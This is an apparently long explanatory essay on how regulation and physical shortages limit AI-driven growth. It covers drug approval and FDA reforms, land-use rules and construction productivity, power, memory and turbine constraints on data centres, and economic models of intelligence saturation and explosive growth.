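Rentosertib is the best-known test of whether AI can both find a drug's target and design its molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start (Buntz, 2025, *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*). Patients on the placebo lost 20.3 millilitres (MedPath, *AI-Discovered Drug Rentosertib Shows Promising Phase IIa Results for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*).

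The difference is encouraging, but only 18 patients took that dose, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that side effect rates were similar in all groups and that longer, larger trials are needed. Chung (2026), in *AI-designed Drug Rentosertib Advances Into Phase III Trial for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, reported the start of one such trial, Insilico's Phase III, in July.

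Insilico took about 18 months to go from the start of the project to choosing a molecule worth developing, in early 2021. AI greatly shortened this stage, which was already the shortest part of the path. Insilico then needed more than five years to reach Phase III.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is further along. Its inventors designed it using physics simulations and machine learning, and in December 2025 Takeda announced that the drug had succeeded in Phase III. But it acts on a protein that an approved psoriasis drug already targeted, so its inventors had to find a better molecule but not a new cause of disease. Other projects have failed in trials, as drugs often do. In 2023 an eczema treatment from the British company BenevolentAI did no better than a placebo in Phase II.

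AI systems can design both small molecules and proteins. Amodei names AlphaProteo, a Google DeepMind program that designs proteins to bind to a chosen target, alongside AlphaFold as a major breakthrough. If, for illustration, one in ten of such a program's designs binds, a laboratory that tests 100 can expect about ten that do, which is plenty to start a project.

A protein can bind its target and still fail as a drug, because the target doesn't matter in the disease, or because the protein is unsafe or doesn't last long enough in the body. Most drugs fail for these reasons, and a higher rate of binding would not prevent those failures.

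### Changes at the FDA

The FDA has begun to loosen several of its requirements at different stages of drug development. In April 2025 it announced a plan to replace much of the animal testing of antibody drugs with computer models and lab-grown human cells. In June it introduced priority vouchers and promised their holders a review in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. Roland also mentions draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their submissions.

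Faster review would help, but not much by itself. Cutting it from 1.3 years to two months would make the average clinical path about 1.1 times as fast. Surrogate endpoints could save more time. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have the FDA accept bone density as a substitute for fractures in osteoporosis trials, and blames most of the delay on scattered data, weak funding and a slow, opaque process. The FDA accepted bone density in December 2025, so companies should be able to run much smaller and shorter trials.

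Australia offers a model for speeding up the first trials in people. An ethics committee reviews most early trials, and the company only has to notify the regulator, which can still stop a trial. Teslo reports that informal interviews with industry leaders suggest Australian sites start trials about twice as fast as American ones. Early trials are also the main source of the human data AI needs to choose better drugs, so they could be worth speeding up even if later trials remain slow.

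Treatments for single patients need different rules, because no one can run a Phase III trial on a mutation that only one person has. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy that they and their partners had made for his mutation in about six months. In November 2025 FDA leaders proposed approving such therapies on results from a few patients, if there is a plausible reason to think the therapy corrects the cause of the disease. Cheap AI design could matter a great deal for these therapies, because each patient needs a new design and no large trial follows.

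For ordinary drugs, the largest change came in February 2026, when FDA leaders announced that one major trial with supporting evidence would normally be enough for approval, instead of two. Companies often run the two trials at the same time, so dropping one saves more money than time. A company that would have run two equally expensive Phase III trials could cut its total trial costs by up to 30 per cent. But the FDA had already approved many cancer and rare-disease drugs based on one trial, so the average saving will be smaller.

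A drug is also more likely to pass one trial by luck than two. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in both of two. If half of the drugs entering Phase III are useless, and a trial detects nine in ten of the good ones, then almost 3 per cent of those that pass a single trial will be useless. If AI improved selection so that only a tenth were useless, the figure would fall to about 0.3 per cent. Regulators could then more safely ask for less evidence, but they would first need to see enough completed trials to believe that the candidates had improved.

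## Houses: land-use rules and building productivity

Builders already know how to put up a good house and don't need years of trials to show that it works. In expensive cities, they mostly lack permission to build. Housing is therefore the clearest case for the view that regulation holds growth back. But American builders have also become less productive over the past half-century, and it is less obvious that land-use rules are to blame.

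### Fifty years of falling productivity

In the 1950s and 1960s, productivity grew faster in US construction than in the economy as a whole, but then it began to fall. Goolsbee and Syverson (2022), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, report that value added per construction worker was about 40 per cent lower in 2020 than in 1970. This is worse than Baumol's example of a string quartet, whose productivity stays the same. If construction productivity had grown by 1 per cent a year instead of falling by 1 per cent, output per worker in the whole economy would now be about 10 per cent higher.

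The obvious suspicion is that the statistics are wrong. Construction's share of GDP in current dollars has hardly changed, so the measured fall comes from the price index that statisticians use to remove inflation. After 1970 this index rose by 5.5 per cent a year for construction, compared with 3.4 per cent for prices in general. Goolsbee and Syverson looked for explanations other than falling productivity:

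| Possible explanation | What the data show |
|---|---|
| Builders lacked equipment | Their capital grew 7.8-fold from 1950 to 2020, against 6.5-fold in the whole economy |
| Statisticians overcounted workers | Three counts of workers moved together, and none jumped around 1970 |
| Materials became more expensive | Their prices rose about as fast as prices in general |
| Wages rose faster than elsewhere | They did, but only by 0.14 percentage points a year |
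| Builders took larger profits | Prices rose by only 1.7 per cent relative to costs in 70 years |

If official counts miss undocumented workers, true productivity is even lower than the figures suggest.

The price index could still be wrong, so Goolsbee and Syverson also counted houses. Builders of single-family homes completed 2.63 homes per employee a year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. Homes got larger, so floor area per employee rose, but by only 0.5 per cent a year, a quarter of the rate of labour productivity growth in the whole economy. Floor area does not measure better insulation and wiring, so builders' productivity may have grown somewhat faster than this. It is very unlikely to have kept up with productivity in manufacturing, where output per worker has risen more than ninefold since 1950.

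### Small projects and small builders

*Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) extended the count of homes per worker back to 1900. The number was flat until the mid-1930s, rose steeply until about 1970 and then fell. General contractors started about 0.96 homes per employee in 1939 and 0.98 in 2022, while the car industry went from about 5 cars per worker to 25. The post-war boom shows that it is possible to build houses more efficiently. Developers such as William Levitt built thousands of similar houses on one site, with crews that repeated a single job at each house.

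D'Amico and colleagues blame land-use controls, which multiplied from about 1970, for much of the later decline. In their model, the chance that a local board approves a project of b homes is

(b₀/b)^ρ

where b₀ is a size small enough to be sure of approval, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much harder it is to get a large project approved. If b₀ is one home and ρ is 0.5, a project of 4 homes has a 50 per cent chance and a project of 100 homes has a 10 per cent chance. Every home that a developer adds to a proposal puts the profit on all the others at risk, so developers propose smaller projects.

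Small projects keep firms small, because one manager can supervise two sites with 100 houses each more easily than 100 sites with two houses each. Small firms have less reason to invest in better methods. A new technique that costs $1 million to develop adds $1,000 to the cost of each house for a firm that builds 1,000 houses, but $100,000 for a firm that builds ten.

In this model, rules that make it expensive to start a company have the opposite effect on firm size. Fewer firms enter, but they are larger and invest more in technology. This may be why manufacturing productivity kept rising even as manufacturing regulations multiplied.

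The evidence fits most of these steps. Two fifths of workers in single-family home building work for firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2 per cent in manufacturing. Building firms with at least 500 employees produce four times as many homes per employee as those with fewer than 20. After 1970, patents per employee rose in manufacturing but fell in construction. D'Amico and colleagues calculate that if half of the link between firm size and productivity is causal, home builders would be about 60 per cent more productive with manufacturing's mix of firm sizes, which would be enough to undo a fall of almost 40 per cent.

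The figure of one half is only an assumption, though. Productive builders tend to grow larger, and large builders hire subcontractors for much of the work, which may inflate their homes per employee. The direct link between regulation and productivity is also weaker. Moving from rules as strict as Atlanta's to rules as strict as San Francisco's is associated with a fall of only about 5 per cent in revenue per construction employee. This could understate the damage, because high prices in San Francisco raise revenue and because comparing cities misses losses they share, such as those from a lack of better building methods. But construction productivity also fell between 1996 and 2019 in 16 of the 29 countries for which Goolsbee and Syverson had data. Land-use rules probably explain a good part of the American decline, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

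### Workers kept out of productive cities

Strict rules can also lower output by keeping people out of the cities where they would produce most. Hsieh and Moretti (2019), in *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, modelled 220 metropolitan areas and concluded that housing limits had lowered US growth by 36 per cent between 1964 and 2009. In their main scenario, GDP in 2009 would have been 3.7 per cent higher if New York, San Francisco and San Jose had adopted the rules of the median city.

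Bryan Caplan pointed out on Econlib in 2021 that these numbers do not match. If growth had been 36 per cent faster than the model's 0.795 per cent a year, output would have been about 14 per cent higher after 45 years. Hsieh and Moretti confirmed they had made arithmetic mistakes.

Greaney (2026), in *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, a comment in the same journal, found more serious problems. When Greaney tried to replicate the main scenario, looser rules lowered output. Errors in the original code explained the difference from the published result. The model's results also depended on the units used to measure population.

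The trouble lies in the formula for housing prices, which Takahashi (2025), in *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, a set of lecture notes, sets out as

price = P̄ × L^γ

where L is the number of workers in the city, P̄ is a constant for that city, and γ is higher where land or rules make building harder. Suppose a city has 4 million of a country's 100 million workers, and reform cuts γ from 1 to 0.5. With workers counted in millions, L^γ falls from 4 to 2 and housing costs half as much. But Hsieh and Moretti set the total population to 1, which makes L equal to 0.04. L^γ then rises from 0.04 to 0.2, so the reform makes housing five times as expensive.

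Greaney instead measures each city's population relative to its 1970 level, so the result does not depend on the units. The reform then raises output, but by about a hundredth as much as Hsieh and Moretti reported. Market Urbanism's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* (2023) puts the gain in an earlier draft at 0.02 per cent of GDP.

Hsieh disputed the critique in a referee report, which Caplan published on Bet On It as *Hsieh replies to Greaney*. According to Market Urbanism, Hsieh argues that Greaney ignores economy-wide adjustments that make the units irrelevant, but this does not answer the charge of coding errors. The journal published Greaney's comment anyway, and the original estimate no longer looks usable.

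But 0.02 per cent is also a poor estimate of what the rules cost, because both versions of the model assume that newcomers lower a city's wages and that nobody becomes more productive by working near other people. Duranton and Puga include that benefit in *Urban Growth and Its Aggregate Implications* (2023). They estimate that doubling a city's population eventually raises earnings by about 6 per cent, partly because people learn more at work in larger cities. In their model, relaxing the rules in seven expensive US cities until their populations are 21 per cent larger on average raises national output by almost 8 per cent. Consumption rises by only about 2 per cent, because larger cities have longer commutes and more expensive housing.

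The model treats all workers as alike. The Mercatus Center's *New Urban Econ Research Shows the Macroeconomic Benefits of Big Cities* objects that the next 20 million New Yorkers would include a smaller share of investment bankers willing to work 70-hour weeks. The true gain is therefore probably smaller than the model's estimate.

| Source | Change in the rules | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and Moretti | Median-city rules in three US cities | 3.7% of GDP |
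| Greaney | The same | About a hundredth of that |
| Duranton and Puga | Looser rules in seven US cities | 7.95% of output, 2.16% of consumption |

Offices and shops face land-use rules too. *The Impact of Commercial Real Estate Regulations on U.S. Output* estimates that moderately relaxing those rules in every US city would raise output by about 3 to 6 per cent.

Some economists doubt that land-use rules explain much of the difference in housing prices and building between cities. In *Response to Furth (2025)*, Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025) defend their finding that rising incomes increase prices and home building by similar amounts in cities with supposedly tight limits and cities with supposedly loose ones.

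A one-time gain of a few per cent of national output seems plausible, but the uncertainty is large. Even a gain of 8 per cent, spread over twenty years, would add only about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth.

### Dourado's four sectors

Dourado is pessimistic about AI in housing, energy, transport and health because computers did not loosen the legal and political limits in any of them. In housing, he had expected the internet to break the hold of estate agents, but in 2023 they still took nearly 6 per cent of the price of most American homes. In energy, digital sensors helped drillers find shale gas and software improved turbines, but a new pipeline or solar farm could face years of delay. In transport, the federal government opposed smaller crews even on freight trains. In health, remote appointments became common only because of a pandemic, and the cost of clinical trials rose from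 $10,000 to $500,000 per patient.

The history supports Dourado's argument better in housing than in energy, where digital tools clearly helped. But the effects of earlier computers may not predict those of AI. A computer in 1995 could store a planning application, but AI can now also read it, check it against the zoning code and draft a reply. Whether that speeds up building depends on what is delaying the application.

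### AI in the planning office

In some places, anyone whose plans meet the written code is entitled to a permit. Officials there mostly check plans against the code, which software can do well. In April 2025, after wildfires destroyed thousands of homes around Los Angeles, California announced that the city and county would get software from Archistar to check rebuilding plans against local codes. Elsewhere, officials or elected councillors decide whether they want the building. England handles most larger applications this way, and checking plans faster doesn't resolve disagreements about whether to allow a building.

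British councils have tested AI on the paperwork around such decisions. A consultation on a local plan, which sets out where an area will allow building, can draw thousands of responses that take staff weeks to read, according to MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), a post on the housing ministry's technology blog. Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025) reports that a tool called PlanAI cut the time to summarise responses from 18.5 hours to 16 minutes.

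That is about 70 times as fast, but it saves little more than two working days on a local plan that takes years. The University of Liverpool's *The government wants local authorities to embrace AI* (2025) notes that PlanAI also mapped where responses came from, so its summaries may be better as well as quicker. Councils in later pilots still needed officers to check its work, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026).

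MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) describes a prototype, presented by the government in June 2026, that is meant to help officers process individual applications faster. A measured cut in applicants' waiting times would be much better evidence of its value than hours saved on summaries. If officers spend 20 hours on an application that takes a year, doing their work instantly could save between a few days and several months, depending on how much of the year was spent waiting for an officer rather than for a committee, a traffic survey or a court.

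### Design software and building robots

AI can also help builders draw plans, estimate costs and schedule deliveries, but these tasks are a small part of the cost of a house. Making them free would save little unless better plans also saved labour on site.

Robots could save more because they would replace site labour. Dourado doubted in 2023 that such capital-intensive methods would pay. Even if the robots work well, the model of D'Amico and colleagues gives a reason for doubt, because a firm that builds ten houses a year has little use for an expensive machine. Rental companies could partly solve this by moving robots between builders.

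AI might also let building firms grow even if their projects stay small. Firms stay small in the model because managers cannot watch many sites at once. Cameras and software that track progress on 100 sites could let one firm run them all, much as better records let Indian mill owners delegate more. Builders could gain some advantages of scale under the present rules, but they would still miss the savings from building hundreds of houses side by side.

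Cheaper construction would do little for buyers where the rules fix the number of homes. Suppose a flat sells for $800,000 and costs $400,000 to build, so permission to build it is worth the other $400,000. If robots halve the cost of building but the city allows no more flats, buyers still compete for the same number and pay $800,000. The value of permission rises to $600,000, and most of the saving goes to the landowner.

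### Cheaper arguments on both sides

AI also makes it easier to oppose a proposed building. A service called Objector offers British residents "policy-backed objections in minutes", according to a Guardian article quoted by IHBC, a professional body for building conservation. Some campaigners encourage supporters to write objection letters with ChatGPT. Developers use AI to draft planning statements (Duck 2026, *What impact is AI having on planning systems?*), and planning authorities use it to process cases.

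A standard model of contests shows why this need not produce faster decisions. A developer submits x pages of argument and the objectors submit y. The developer's chance of winning is x/(x + y), each page costs c, and winning is worth V to either side. Each side adds pages until another one costs more than it is worth, which happens at

x = y = V/(4c)

If AI cuts the cost of a page to a tenth, both sides write ten times as many pages. Each still spends V/4 and still has an even chance of winning, but the council has ten times as much to read.

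Real disputes are less symmetrical. Producing arguments cheaply probably helps residents more than developers, who could already afford planning consultants. Objectors can also win through delay alone. A developer who has borrowed $10 million at 8 per cent pays $800,000 in interest for each year of waiting and may give up, even with the better case.

Councils can use AI to read the extra pages, and a program that reduces 5,000 letters to a dozen distinct points would make sending so many less effective. But someone has to check those points. The planning lawyer Sebastian Charles warns in The Negotiator's *'Supercharged' AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* that councillors could easily believe AI-written speeches full of invented case law. Even if both sides' claims are accurate and AI can find a compromise, councillors still have to weigh the wishes of people who want homes against those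 of people who want the street left alone.

One commenter on Dourado's essay suggested using language models to write letters in support of new housing, and hoped that better facts would give that side the advantage. That might happen, but the people who would gain most often live elsewhere. They don't yet know that they would move in, and they can't vote in the city even if AI writes letters for them.

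### Changing the rules

People can choose to change land-use rules, unlike the time a tumour takes to grow, and the case for changing them gets stronger as they do more economic harm. Another commenter on Dourado's essay argued that obstruction matters when growth is 2 or 3 per cent but probably won't at 20 or 30. This assumes that growth can reach such rates while permits for homes and power lines remain slow, which is the point in dispute. The weaker claim that large potential gains attract reformers is more convincing.

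Governments sometimes change such rules, but it can take half a century. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the 1973 ban on supersonic flight over land, one of Dourado's examples. The same month, after decades of rising housing prices, California exempted most new housing in built-up areas from its 1970 environmental review law.

Local rules can even become stricter as the potential gains from loosening them rise. In Duranton and Puga's model, existing residents choose the rules that suit them best. When a city becomes more productive, more people want to move in, and residents tighten the rules to avoid congestion. American data fit this prediction. If AI makes a few cities much richer, their residents may resist newcomers more strongly, and the people who lose from this have no say in the rules.

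São Paulo loosened its zoning rules to let developers build more along transport corridors. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating the Economic Value of Zoning Reform* (2026) quotes estimates that the reform increased the housing stock by 1.6 per cent and lowered prices by 0.4 per cent. The total gain was worth 0.65 per cent of the city's GDP. Much of it went to developers, while existing homeowners lost wealth to future buyers.

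Reform is therefore more likely where a state or national government can overrule local residents, or where developers can share their gains with those residents. Cheaper building would leave developers more to share. For the $800,000 flat in the example, halving the construction cost would free another $200,000 that a developer could offer the neighbours as lower taxes, a new park or cash, if the law allows it.

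## Data centres: electricity, chips and other scarce inputs

A company can copy an AI model in minutes, but it needs chips to run each copy and electricity to power the chips. In 2026, companies selling AI were short of both. Their experience is evidence of how quickly people can relieve physical shortages and how much it helps to have better thinking.

### Electricity and grid connections

American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, according to the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. That was 4.4 per cent of the national total and three times their 2014 consumption. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres worldwide used about 1.5 per cent of all electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030.

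Arshad (2026), in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, cites growth rates from the insurance broker Howden of 19 per cent a year for data centres' power demand and 2 per cent for the grid. The grid can meet this demand for a while because data centres still use a small share of all electricity. If that share is 5 per cent, their extra demand each year equals about 1 per cent of total supply, or half of what the grid adds. But at those rates their share would reach 10 per cent in under five years. They would then need nearly all of the new supply, leaving very little for electric cars and factories.

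The more immediate problem is location. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but can't get it to them. The Stargate campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 gigawatts, equal to the peak demand of 313,000 typical American homes. Few places have that much spare capacity on their power lines.

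Utilities can take years to connect a data centre to the grid (Osmonbekov 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (Mercer 2026) says that a data centre takes one to three years to build, and the grid infrastructure for it takes five to fifteen. New power plants also wait for connections. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical plant completed in 2023 had applied for its grid connection nearly five years earlier, compared with less than two years for plants completed in the early 2000s.

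PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price was $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 and $270 for the following year. It then hit a price cap in each of the next two auctions, at $329 and $333. In the second, held in December 2025, PJM still bought 6.6 gigawatts less than it needed to meet its reliability target.

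### Turbines, transformers and memory chips

A developer can avoid the queue for the grid by building a power plant next to the data centre, but there is also a long wait for gas turbines. In July 2026 the manufacturer GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Those turbines could power almost a hundred data centres the size of the one in Abilene, though many will go to ordinary utilities. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are scarce too. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for one at 128 weeks in mid-2025.

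The sharpest price rises have been in memory. DRAM chips hold the data that a processor is working on, and AI servers need a lot of them. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports estimates from the research firm Counterpoint that DRAM makers' revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, at nearly $200 billion, while shipments rose by only about 4 per cent. This implies that the average price was about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier. Supply grows this little for very few goods when the price rises so much, even within a year.

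In this case it is possible to watch a weak link take over a budget. According to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), the big cloud companies' capital spending will rise by 98 per cent in 2026 and another 50 per cent in 2027. It expects DRAM and NAND flash, the chips that store data, to take 47 per cent of that spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. If total spending in 2025 was 100, the forecast implies:

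| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 198 | 297 |
| Memory | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |

Cloud companies would thus spend 50% more in 2027 but, after paying for memory, have slightly less left for processors, buildings and power. One would expect this if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between memory and the other inputs is below 1.

The DRAM shortage may ease in 2027, although forecasts conflict. TrendForce expected prices to rise by 10 to 15 per cent in the last quarter of 2026, but by at most 5 per cent a quarter in the second half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). Industry sources, however, expect the leading manufacturers to supply 30 to 50 per cent less for two or three quarters (Han, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, 2026). Both forecasts could be right only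 if phone and laptop makers cut their orders sharply.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that AI was already raising consumers' costs. Prices for memory, other data-centre inputs and software had risen enough to increase headline inflation.

### Anthropic's computing bill

The shortage also shows in AI companies' accounts. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. Its operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed computing capacity bought on short contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals.

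That explanation is incomplete, because the expenses also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes the donation charges and stock-based pay, is a better measure of the strain. It fell from 19 to 15 per cent of revenue, largely because of short-term computing. On quarterly revenue of $17 billion, that drop amounts to about $700 million, which is substantial but not crippling.

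Meanwhile, Anthropic's price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. Machine intelligence was getting cheaper even though some of the inputs used to produce it were getting more expensive.

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals roughly 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further computing payments outside that total. Anthropic expects much of the new capacity to replace its expensive short-term contracts. Such long commitments are dangerous for the buyer if demand is lower than expected, but they also help end the shortage, because a supplier with a firm order can more safely pay for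 a new factory.

### How shortages ease

At first, a higher price mostly moves existing supply from one buyer to another. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) describes consumer electronics makers struggling to absorb the cost of memory while AI servers keep driving demand. Since total shipments barely grew, much of the extra memory in data centres must have been diverted from other products. AI companies can expand quickly by outbidding other buyers while they are a small part of the market, but a whole economy can't expand this way because it has nobody else to outbid.

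High prices should eventually bring new supply. In 2025 GE Vernova announced plans to raise its turbine output to about 20 gigawatts a year in 2026 and 24 by 2028. It also agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench Group, which makes high-voltage equipment (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). Even at 24 gigawatts a year, the July backlog would take almost five years to fill. Turbine makers have reason to be cautious about expanding, because American orders collapsed after a boom around 2000. By October 2026 orders were already slowing, perhaps because demand had weakened or because few customers wanted to wait until 2031.

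Companies can also substitute one source of power for another. In 2024, xAI used mobile gas turbines to open its first data centre in Memphis before the local grid could fully supply it. It installed large batteries to smooth sudden swings in demand. Arshad reports that other large technology companies are now turning to their own gas plants.

Making demand flexible may cost less than building another power plant. In August 2025 Google agreed with two American utilities to reduce its AI work when demand on the grid is high. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that year that existing American plants could serve 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25 per cent of their yearly consumption, equivalent to switching off for about 22 hours. This supports Gillett's view that generation is not the main problem. But the estimate doesn't cover local lines, so it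 doesn't show that the extra power could be delivered.

Designing more efficient models relieves all these shortages at once, by substituting thinking directly for physical inputs. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. If demand for AI work stayed constant, the computing it required would fall by two thirds annually, and there would soon be a glut of chips. That hasn't happened because people have used the computing saved to run larger models and give them more work.

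### Physical limits and permission

Better rules could relieve only some of these shortages. If legislators removed every legal obstacle tomorrow, memory and transformers would be just as scarce. Chip makers, for example, would still need years to build and equip a factory. But some power lines would be finished a decade sooner. Developers proposed the SunZia line, which runs about 550 miles from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 and began building it only in 2023. They expected construction to take about three years.

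AI should be able to speed up part of the process of connecting new plants and data centres to the grid. Engineers have to simulate how each one would affect the rest of the network, and requests pile up while they do it. This is cognitive labour, and in 2025 PJM began working with Google on AI tools to speed it up. After the simulations, somebody still has to install the transformers and get permission for the lines.

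Local opposition has become a serious obstacle to data centres, as it is to housing. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, lists it alongside shortages of equipment and skilled labour as a threat even to projects that large technology companies support. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Delayed projects count towards that total in the same way as cancelled ones.

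Developers can sometimes get round a refusal. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue after residents objected to its use of water and power. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city, and switched to a cooling system that needed much less water. Neighbours may still object to the noise, the power lines and their electricity bills, not all of which a better design can fix.

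### When returns to intelligence level off

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, build a model of an economy in which physical shortages like these limit what AI can achieve. Kording is a neuroscientist and Marinescu an economist. They divide production into an intelligence sector, whose work people or machines can do remotely, and a physical sector, which includes in-person work such as surgery and classroom teaching. Their formula for total output has the same form as the one for weak links:

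Y = [τ·P^(−r) + (1 − τ)·I^(−r)]^(−1/r), where r = (1 − σ)/σ

P is the output of the physical sector, I is the output of the intelligence sector, and τ is the weight on physical output. Each sector uses labour and its own kind of capital, and workers can move between sectors. Intelligence output grows slightly less than proportionally with AI capital.

If σ is below 1 and P stays fixed, output again has a ceiling, which is

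P × τ^(−1/r)

Kording and Marinescu's baseline has σ = 0.6 and τ = 0.2. If P and I both start at 1, output is also 1. With P held at 1, ten times as much intelligence raises output to 4.4, a hundred times as much to 8.7, and a thousand times as much to 10.5. No amount of intelligence can raise it above 11.2.

They conclude that the rapid growth of AI "does not fundamentally alter the overall dynamics of growth". But that seems too strong for their own numbers. An economy that grew 11-fold over twenty years would be growing by almost 13 per cent a year, faster than China did after 1978. The height of the ceiling also depends heavily on two parameters that nobody has measured. Kording and Marinescu borrowed σ from studies of capital and labour in manufacturing, and they chose τ to illustrate a particular path for wages. Within the ranges they test, the ceiling could be almost anywhere:

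| σ | Ceiling on output if τ = 0.35 | If τ = 0.2 | If τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 11 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 13,000 | 2 million | 1 billion |

In Kording and Marinescu's model, if the amount of AI capital is fixed, automation at first raises wages, because physical workers benefit from better and cheaper thinking. Later it lowers them, as former office workers crowd into physical jobs. If AI capital keeps growing quickly during the transition, wages rise throughout and then level off. Kording and Marinescu therefore suggest subsidising physical capital, which would make physical jobs more productive.

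### Room for more energy and land

Whether output levels off soon depends on how fast the physical sector can grow. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate how far growth could go before energy or land ran out. By their figures, the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar power as people use, though the true ratio is nearer 9,000 because they understate the sunlight and overstate energy use. About 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land is built up, which leaves room for roughly a 60-fold expansion.

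If energy use grows as fast as output, a thousandfold increase takes about 234 years at 3 per cent a year and 26 years at 30 per cent. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) stress how quickly exponential growth reaches its limits. They think AI could raise growth in electricity use from 3 to 15 per cent a year, which would produce a thousandfold increase in 49 years. They are right that such growth must end, but it could transform the economy first. Land would run short sooner, after about 16 years of 30 per cent growth, if builders never learned to use it more intensively.

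Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to roughly estimate the chance of a new bottleneck. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since farming began, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, slow population growth. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40 per cent chance that another will appear before growth speeds up by a further factor of ten. One past case is weak evidence, and their own final estimate is substantially lower. They judge it "unlikely" that scarce physical inputs will block explosive growth, which they define as at least 30 per cent a year.

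Over the next few decades, the stock of energy and land will probably matter less than how fast people can build solar farms, chip factories and copper mines. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China's growth reached about 15 per cent in its best years, so growth of 30 per cent would require only doubling that peak, with AI to help. In the memory market, however, a 4.5-fold rise in price brought only 4 per cent more chips in a year. This doesn't settle the matter, because new chip factories take longer than a year to build and people, rather than AI, built all the existing ones. But it suggests that the first few years of very high demand would bring high prices rather than explosive growth.

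### Robots that build robots

Physical output need not stay scarce if machines can do physical work too. In Kording and Marinescu's model, the physical sector is hard to expand because it needs human workers, whose number grows by less than 1 per cent a year. If robots could replace them, companies could expand by buying more robots, which could also build factories, power plants and more robots. No input in the model would then be fixed, so output could keep growing until land, energy or materials ran out.

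Kording and Marinescu accept that robots could take over much of the physical work but doubt that this will happen soon. They cite a fall in the average price of an industrial robot from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, or roughly 5 per cent a year, whereas the price of a given AI task has been halving about every six months. The 2025 robot price was a forecast, since their source dates from 2021. If robots do take over that work, they would apply the same model to the tasks that still need people.

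Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula that shows how much robot prices matter. In a simple model without technological progress, output grows by at least 30 per cent a year if

cost of a digital worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They estimate that enough computing hardware to match one human brain costs about $15,000, which makes the necessary investment rate 20 per cent, about what Western countries have managed. But they leave out the cost of robots, and they assume that heavy demand doesn't push up the price of computing. Changing those assumptions in their formula gives:

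| What each digital worker needs | Average cost | Investment rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Computing only | $15,000 | 20% |
| Computing at twice the price | $30,000 | 32% |
| Computing, plus a $100,000 robot for three workers in ten | $45,000 | 43% |
| Computing, plus a $100,000 robot for every worker | $115,000 | 83% |

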